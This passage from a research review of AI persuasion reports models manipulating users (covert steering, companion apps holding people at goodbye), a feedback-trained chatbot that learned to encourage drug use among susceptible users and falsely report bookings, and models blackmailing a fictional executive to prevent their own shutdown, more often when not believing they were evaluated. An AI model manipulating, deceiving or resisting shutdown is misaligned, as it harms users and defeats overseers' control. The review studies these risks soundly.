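Most participants did not seem to realize they were being manipulated. Among shoppers, 97.5% called the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 87% for the manipulative assistant and 79% for the one with the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, but 13% of shoppers with the manipulative assistant and 29% of those whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of them. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective. In the emotional situations, at most 10% of participants mentioned such signs.

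### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with nine studies and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, personal finance and health.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone else talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. For half of them, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive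 them or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

Afterwards, participants could act on their decision at some cost to themselves. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen strategy or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. At the end, participants learned that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy. Propensity is the share of its replies that contain a manipulative tactic, and efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or act after talking to it than after reading the cards. To measure propensity, they had another AI model judge whether replies in the policy conversations used any of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning a group of people, and false urgency. The judge found at least one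 tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate, because the judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

Explicit steering led Gemini to give more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but it did not produce significantly more change on policy. There, both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition. In finance, explicit steering did better on one measure, making people surer of a choice they already leaned towards. In health, it made more people switch sides than either the cards or non-explicit steering did.

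Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to end up agreeing with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group. But Gemini may have used guilt because a person was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants showed less strengthening of their beliefs on policy and health but were more willing to commit money. Most of the large persuasion experiments recruited British or American adults, so their averages may be poor predictors of results in other countries.

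The design measures covert steering better than it measures harm. Gemini promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and either could suit a particular investor. Sabour and colleagues provide clearer evidence of harm because they included a worse choice in every situation. The comparison with cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the ordinary advantage of conversation over static text. The comparison between the two versions of Gemini is more useful for isolating the effect of the manipulative tactics.

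### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their developers benefit when users stay longer. A user who says goodbye has stated that they want to leave, which makes it easier to tell when a reply works against their wishes.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers classified the chatbot's reply. They collected 200 farewells per app. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too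 soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer or described it physically holding the user back.

Real users may see these replies less often, since many never say goodbye. Only 12% to 23% of chatbot conversations in three datasets contained a farewell, although the share rose in longer conversations. The audit also cannot show whether developers designed the tactics or the models learned them in training.

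To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Software randomly chose the chatbot's reply. Participants could leave at once by clicking a button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
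| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the result as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people did almost nothing after a neutral farewell. Even the most effective tactic kept them for less than a minute and a half longer. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely.

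In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The hint does not seem to require a close relationship to work, though such short conversations provide little evidence about people who have confided in the same companion for months.

Manipulation may drive users away in the long run, so the team showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked them to imagine using the app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after the claim of need. After the hint, the tactic that had held people longest, it averaged 43, no higher than after the neutral reply, although people recognized the hint as more manipulative. Real users might react differently if they heard the same hint every evening.

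### Training that rewards approval

A model can also learn to manipulate without any instruction to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this in a simulation. They were concerned that developers would train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. The training repeated four steps:

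1. A chatbot based on Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model rates the replies as those users would.
3. Training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot begins the next round.

In one scenario, users sought help with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated responsible advice higher, but some rated encouragement higher. Even when only 2% of users favored encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use among them while advising everyone else responsibly. It recognized them from background details, and the effect persisted when those details did not describe them as gullible.

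A simple calculation shows why their rarity did not prevent this. Let g be the share of susceptible users, a the approval a harmful reply gains from each of them, and b the approval it loses with everyone else. Giving the harmful reply to all users pays only if

g × a > (1 − g) × b

With g at 2%, a must be more than 49 times as large as b. Now suppose the chatbot recognizes a share h of the susceptible users and mistakes a share f of the others for them. Targeting pays if

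g × h × a > (1 − g) × f × b

If a and b are equal, h is 80% and f is 1%, the left side is 0.016a and the right side is about 0.010a. Targeting therefore raises the average rating, so training will favour it.

Countermeasures had mixed results. In another scenario, which involved bookings, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice on drugs and similar problems, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the harmful behaviour, since a chatbot that misbehaves with 2% of users can appear normal if the test conversations don't resemble theirs.

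The simulation used small models from 2024 and no real users, partly because of cost and ethical problems, so it demonstrates a mechanism but not how common it is in commercial chatbots. Williams and colleagues cite work from the same period by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' ratings can lead a model to mislead the evaluators about whether its answers are correct. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested how real people react to manipulation, but the researchers gave the chatbots their hidden goals or had them send manipulative messages copied from existing apps. These experiments show that such behaviour can work on people, but they don't show that training on approval produces it.

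### Whether manipulation goes further than argument

None of these experiments compares a manipulative assistant with an honest advocate for the same option, which would be the most informative comparison. The neutral shopping assistant gave balanced help, so the 33-point gap combines the effects of losing that help, hearing one-sided arguments and being deceived. Another group could have used an assistant that openly recommended the bad product and gave only true reasons. Concealment may even reduce influence. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than one that promoted them openly.

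Giving an AI extra tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal in the shopping experiment and in most of Google DeepMind's results. In the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. When there is already a reasonable case to make, the evidence so far gives little reason to think that manipulation greatly raises the maximum effect of a conversation.

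Manipulation probably matters more when the honest case is weak. A model arguing for conspiracy theories lost most of its persuasive effect when it had to tell the truth. A companion chatbot has no good argument for keeping a user who wants to leave, but a teasing hint can get them to stay. Manipulation may therefore be useful mainly for aims that argument cannot serve, rather than for having a larger effect on people.

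The measured effects may be too low because ethics rules exclude the strongest tests. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, and Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm. The people these rules protect may be the most susceptible to manipulation. Among the shoppers, those with lower self-esteem switched to bad products somewhat more often, but this is weak evidence because self-esteem was one of many traits analyzed.

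Averages would hardly reveal such a group. Suppose a tactic moves 98% of people by 10 points and the other 2% by 60. The average effect is 11 points (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 60). A study that screened out the susceptible 2% would find an average of 10, which is nearly right, but it would leave out the people in most danger.

Detection and loss of trust reduce an AI system's influence, but they take time. A shopper who orders a tracker that never arrives will stop trusting the assistant, and quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after catching it in an error. This loss of trust limits a chatbot that depends on returning users, but it offers much less protection when the manipulator needs only one decision and the victim discovers the harm afterwards.

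### Developers' thresholds

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities they test for and how they respond. In its first framework, from late 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. It rated persuasion on a scale from low to critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced its list of risks to three and dropped persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is measurable, but its average effects are modest and fade within months, so it is arguably neither severe nor irreversible. However, those averages are weak evidence about how persuasion might affect a single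 irreversible decision.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Such rules can prohibit harmful uses, but they do not measure how persuasive a new model is. Akbulut and colleagues include the December 2025 Model Spec among developers' documents that refer to manipulation or related concepts.

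In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory" when it presented its human experiments the following March.

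Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse. The update added lower warning levels for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. Google may still release a model above the critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities. The critical level could therefore restrain Google less if competitors release equally manipulative models.

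Google DeepMind's own experiments show how hard such a threshold is to apply. The number of manipulative replies did not reliably predict their effect, and results from one topic or country did not carry over to another. The threshold also covers only misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm. It would therefore exclude a chatbot like the one in the 2024 simulation, where nobody intended to harm the susceptible 2%.

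## AI persuasion outside experiments

Anyone who wants to influence the public has been able to use persuasive chatbots for several years. If the effects found in experiments carried over to ordinary life, some sign of them should be visible by now. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is no such sign. He accepts that AI persuades better than expert humans in studies, but in elections and on social media he finds only expensive failures and fake accounts that nobody listens to.

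Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, which a door-to-door canvasser has to win quickly. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterms, according to Tadepalli. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

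This is weak evidence about chatbots. AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages, and AI has mostly shown no advantage over human writers in that format, so there is little reason to expect them to win more votes than ordinary advertisements. A polling error of four points could also easily hide an AI effect of half a point. The results do make it unlikely that AI swung the vote by many points towards the party that used it most.

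Text messaging is a better test because the voter can reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle, and that two-way exchanges between volunteers and voters have measurably affected voters' behaviour. In 2026 a few campaigns used AI for these conversations. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

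At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign that texts a million voters gets 17,000 replies. If every reply led to a conversation that made the person 5 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, the campaign would gain 850 supporters, fewer than one for every 1,000 voters it texted. No poll could detect an effect that small. The chatbot might therefore be as persuasive as in the experiments and still have no detectable effect on overall support, because so few people talk to it.

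The reply rate comes from the campaign itself, and without a randomized comparison it doesn't show whether anyone changed their vote.

### Influence operations

Governments and other groups also use AI in covert influence operations, which spread propaganda through accounts that hide who runs them. OpenAI began publishing reports on these operations in 2024. Tadepalli points out that none of the five in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

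That report predates the models that beat champion debaters. OpenAI can also report only what it detects, and it has no record of what operators do with open models on their own computers. Clumsy operations are probably easier to catch, so the ones that become public may be less skilled than average.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by an organization called the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible for accounts that sound like a chatbot. But people can't count the fakes they don't recognize, and the Zurich team's Reddit accounts seem to have blended in well.

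Slow adoption may also explain part of the gap. The contests in which AI beat expert persuaders ended only in May 2026, six months before the midterms, and organizations need time to turn a research result into a working campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now hold text conversations with members of the public. If this becomes common, the failure of earlier operations that mainly posted messages will be a poor guide to how well later ones work.

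For these reasons, the lack of known successes should lower our estimate of the power of covert AI persuasion only somewhat, and less than a failed campaign with a proper control group would. These reasons are not evidence that covert AI persuasion works.

### Attention and persuasive skill

In September 2026, before the midterms, Simon argued that persuasiveness is the easy part. AI has made persuasion cheap in principle, since a campaign needs fewer people to hold the conversations. But the campaign still has to get people's attention, and changing a view they already hold is even harder. Simon expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, "for good and ill". For example, a health service with an excellent chatbot for quitting smoking would still have to get smokers to talk to it.

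People may also resent being contacted by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments force exposure on participants and ignore whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. The paper examines this question in a preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. A campaign that annoys most of the people it contacts could lose more support than it gains from the few who reply.

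*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention, building relationships and deceiving people. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI systems fall somewhere between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness. Linch gives more weight to AI's small visible impact than to the experiments, but also thinks ethical limits keep experiments from showing all that the models can do.

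Linch can rate AI below professionals and Tadepalli can call it superhuman in studies, and both can be right about the evidence. Forecasts depend on why AI has trouble engaging people outside studies. If today's systems are just bad at attracting attention, better ones may succeed. If most people don't want to discuss politics with any stranger who contacts them, extra skill will help much less.

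### The cost of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to get people's attention. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for reduced college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

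They then calculated the cost of each persuaded voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

As their example of traditional campaigning, Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid survey, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The team chose 1%, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. Practitioners reported paying $50 per 1,000 views, so the estimated cost of persuading one person is $100.

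For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that the whole 5-point effect would carry over.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
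| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* puts the range for chatbots at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. The rest of the money went on advertisements, payments to participants and Prolific's fees. If AI companies gave their models away, the cost of persuading a voter through the unpaid Meta advertisements would fall only from $74 to $73.

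The chatbot's apparent advantage depends heavily on the different discounts applied to it and to the YouTube advertisement. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect outside the survey, as the median expert estimated, instead of 1%, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At 1%, but with Google's advertised prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, it would cost $5 to $16. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

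Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, because someone who types replies to a chatbot must be giving it some attention, while a viewer can look away from an advertisement. But on Meta without payment, the chatbot becomes more expensive than the $100 advertisement if it keeps less than 74% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

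The team also counted conversations in which the person wrote only one message. Of the 102 conversations from the $1 offer, the person wrote at least two messages in 73. Counting only those raises the cost from $53 to $73.

The word "voter" is also too strong, because the experiments measured support for policies, not votes. Campaign contact in general elections has almost no average effect on candidate choice, so winning an actual vote would probably cost more with either method.

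Better models could lower the price. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video on immigration. If the same ratio applied to the lasting effect, that effect would be about 7.5 points and the price would fall from $74 to $49. A more persuasive chatbot wouldn't draw a larger audience unless people also enjoyed talking to it more.

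The audience for persuasive chatbots is small. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, fewer than 1 in 100 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000. A month-long YouTube campaign that reached 42 million people would persuade 21,000.

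From these figures, they conclude that traditional advertising is easier to scale. But the two methods persuade about the same share of people who see an advertisement, 0.44 per 1,000 through the chatbot and 0.5 per 1,000 through YouTube. Advertising has a clear advantage only if the 1% discount is too harsh. At 14%, the same YouTube campaign would persuade about 294,000 people.

### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

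A company whose chatbot people already use every day could have it slip political arguments into ordinary conversations, without paying for users' attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested how well this works in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people.

Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

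| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift in support for the policy position |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were equal in size and first ratings correlated at 0.8 with final ones, the stealth effect has a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero, but even the upper end of the interval would be less than a quarter of the overt effect.

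The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat. The effect of an overt conversation at the end of the experiment had little time to wear off, whereas some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. If only 40% of the overt effect lasted, as it did after a month in the British experiments, the remaining effect would be 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the stealth effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's evidence is the best so far on everyday use. The small effect could arise because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or because a few arguments in the middle of other help are easy to ignore. If the topic rarely came up, the effect could be larger for subjects that people raise more often, or when a chatbot steers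 the conversation towards politics, although steering would also make the agenda easier to notice.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

A chatbot can influence its users without a hidden agenda, because any answer about a tax proposal, for example, includes some facts and leaves out others. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that everyday exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. Such a shift isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since people who learn about a policy may have good reason to change their minds.

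Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited what ChatGPT told 160 of its users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). A browser extension sent a set of election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

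ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so asking twice under each setting helps separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

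*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a repeat of the audit with 167 people about a week after the election. When people asked whom they should have voted for given a priority such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The change in wording from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" may explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain the missing citations. A chatbot's political behaviour can evidently change for many users at once within days.

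Both analyses are preliminary. They measured ChatGPT's answers to scripted questions, not what users would have asked or whether the answers changed their minds. Answers that lean towards the user's own party would mostly confirm existing views, which fits the prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI will reinforce existing patterns more than it transforms opinion. Such answers could still affect turnout, because the extra signatures in the petition experiment came mainly from people who already agreed.

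The number of people exposed to AI persuasion is even less certain than its effect on each of them. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. And 65% say they see AI-generated summaries in search engines at least sometimes.

Suppose a provider used stealth persuasion on everyone who consults its chatbot about an election. Suppose also that half of these users opposed the policy it was promoting, and that Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point applied to those opponents. If 8% of the roughly 260 million American adults used the chatbot this way, the provider would win over roughly 100,000 people, and if 40% did, it would win over roughly 500,000. Both figures are far higher than the 21,000 that Chen and colleagues expect from a month of YouTube advertising. Unlike an advertiser, the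 provider would not pay for each contact, but it would risk its reputation if an audit like Princeton's found a consistent slant.

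## Whether the results extend to key decision-makers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can persuade a key decision-maker to make a consequential decision. A key decision-maker is someone who can individually grant or withhold major authority, resources or access, such as a minister, a chief executive or a senior official. In the conversation experiments, the people whose opinions moved by 10 or 15 points were volunteers whose answers had no consequences.

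Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems beat champion debaters, caution that people who would not choose to join such conversations may respond differently. They also warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including their auditors' judgments. The closest evidence comes from officials whom humans tried to inform or lobby, professionals advised by software, and cases of fraud and simulated blackmail.

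### Officials, research and lobbying

Brazilian mayors are a good stand-in for powerful individuals. Voters elect them directly, and they have considerable personal power over local policy, including primary schools and preventive health care. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with mayors and other officials from 2,150 municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a randomized trial of such a programme. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most officials who learned a result moved their estimate towards it, and they moved further when the trial was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimate. Hjort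 and colleagues found little sign that officials interpreted the evidence to fit their existing views, although the data were not precise enough to rule this out.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in Brasília, the researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on a simple policy, sending taxpayers a reminder letter. The presenter summarized trials showing that such letters increase tax payments. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town sent the letters. In the control group, 32% of towns did, and attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 3.8 points (0.379 × 10).

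So political leaders respond to information, and a single session can change what a government does more than a year later. But the letters were cheap and easy to send, and a third of towns already used them. The mayors also heard true evidence about a policy that would bring in money, from an organization they trusted. Someone trying to get a mayor to give a contract to a front company would have none of these advantages.

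Lobbying can also change how legislators vote. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole report that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. A call shows a legislator that a voter cares about the bill, which may matter more than the caller's argument. An AI system could try to exploit this by contacting legislators under the names of invented constituents.

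Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 test of that idea. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used the letters to train GPT-3 to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators in the United States. The response rate was only 2% lower for the AI-written emails than for the human-written ones, and on gun control and health policy the rates were almost identical.

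Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Later models rarely make errors like that. Replying doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their position. Fake letters may also become less effective the more they are used, because legislators who expect them can give mail less weight and rely on polls and town meetings instead.

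### Judges and cadets with AI advice

Judges can take away people's liberty, and some already receive recommendations from software. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw such a score changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

In the first randomized field trial, judges who received the software's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rate in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from that of judges who did not receive them. The judges may have made some of the same decisions without the software, so it may have changed fewer than 70% of them. Outside that trial, judges also often overruled risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

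These results suggest that officials don't simply do what a computer tells them. But a risk score is just a number or a category. A chatbot might have more influence because it can give reasons, answer objections and flatter the judge.

Professional judges can reason poorly too. *Man and machine* reports that, in experiments with invented cases, irrelevant numbers pulled judges' estimates towards them (an effect called anchoring) and the framing of a question affected their answers. A 1975 study found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is right, a trusted adviser with a regular place in the process can strongly influence an expert who believes they are deciding independently. But prosecutors may instead have learned to recommend what the judges would accept.

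Newer assistants can do much more than produce a score. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive the chatbot JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, the chatbot with only general training, or general training alone. Judges mainly used the chatbot to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Courts where more judges had received both the chatbot and training in how to use it resolved more cases. Text that a classifier attributed to AI became more common in the opinions of judges with access to the chatbot.

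JudgeGPT was not meant to persuade judges, and Mehmood and colleagues found little evidence that it changed how they wrote about gender or religion. The trial still makes it plausible that a persuasive system could reach people with authority. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models beforehand, yet some soon made the chatbot part of their work.

Military training may help people judge when to trust an algorithm's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. After answering, the cadets received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. In an earlier survey, 702 members of the public in nine countries had done the same task. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, and they were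 less prone to rely on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to become cadets, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Cadets are future officers who have not yet commanded anyone in a war. The researchers had also thought the opposite result plausible, because officers under time pressure might hand more of their decisions to a machine.

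### Fraud and borrowed authority

Strong convictions protect people less against fraud than against argument, because a deceiver can get what they want without changing the target's opinion about anything important. For example, an administrator who types a password into a fake login page still believes that outsiders should not have it.

In spear phishing, an attacker writes a message for a particular person to get them to click a link or reveal information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 101 participants. An AI system searched the internet for information about each target and used it to write them a personalized email. The table shows how many people clicked the link.

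| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human corrections | 56% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 points. The advantage over generic emails is clear, but AI could be noticeably better or worse than the experts. Information about the target seems more useful here than in political persuasion, where personalization added very little, plausibly because a good argument about taxes works on many people, while a fraudster needs to know details such as which conference the target just attended.

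However, a click is only the first step. The target may not enter a password, and a second login check may stop an attacker who has one. The participants were also ordinary volunteers without a security team filtering their mail.

A fraud against the engineering company Arup shows how much money impersonators can get from a single employee. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, purportedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing, but after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

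The worker had authority over the payments. The fraudsters impersonated someone entitled to order them, so they did not need to persuade the worker to give money to criminals. They also controlled the video call that seemed to confirm the order. If the worker had phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, the fraud would probably have failed.

Criminals planned this attack and used AI as a tool, so it does not show that an AI system could have run it alone. No one can calculate a success rate from it either, because companies rarely publicize failed attempts. The attack does show that an employee with access to large sums can fall for a fake, even after having doubts.

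### Blackmail and other threats

Coercion does not require the victim to believe anything false. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations in which 16 leading models worked as email agents for fictional companies. In one, the model read company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It could send messages without approval.

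Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and put the compromising information right in front of it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was being evaluated.

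These percentages measure how often models made a threat in a particular scenario. The executive was fictional, so the experiment could not test whether a real one would give in, call the police or confess to his wife. Even a model that sent the threat in every run might never succeed in coercing a real executive.

Whether a threat works depends on what the victim expects to happen next. If victims weigh the costs coolly, they will give in when

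(r − c) × H > C

where r is the chance of exposure if they refuse, c the chance of exposure even if they comply, H the harm from exposure and C the harm from complying. Suppose a minister thinks the blackmailer will publish her messages with a probability of 80% if she refuses and 30% if she complies, since blackmailers often come back for more. If exposure would cost her 100 units, complying makes sense only if it costs her less than 50.

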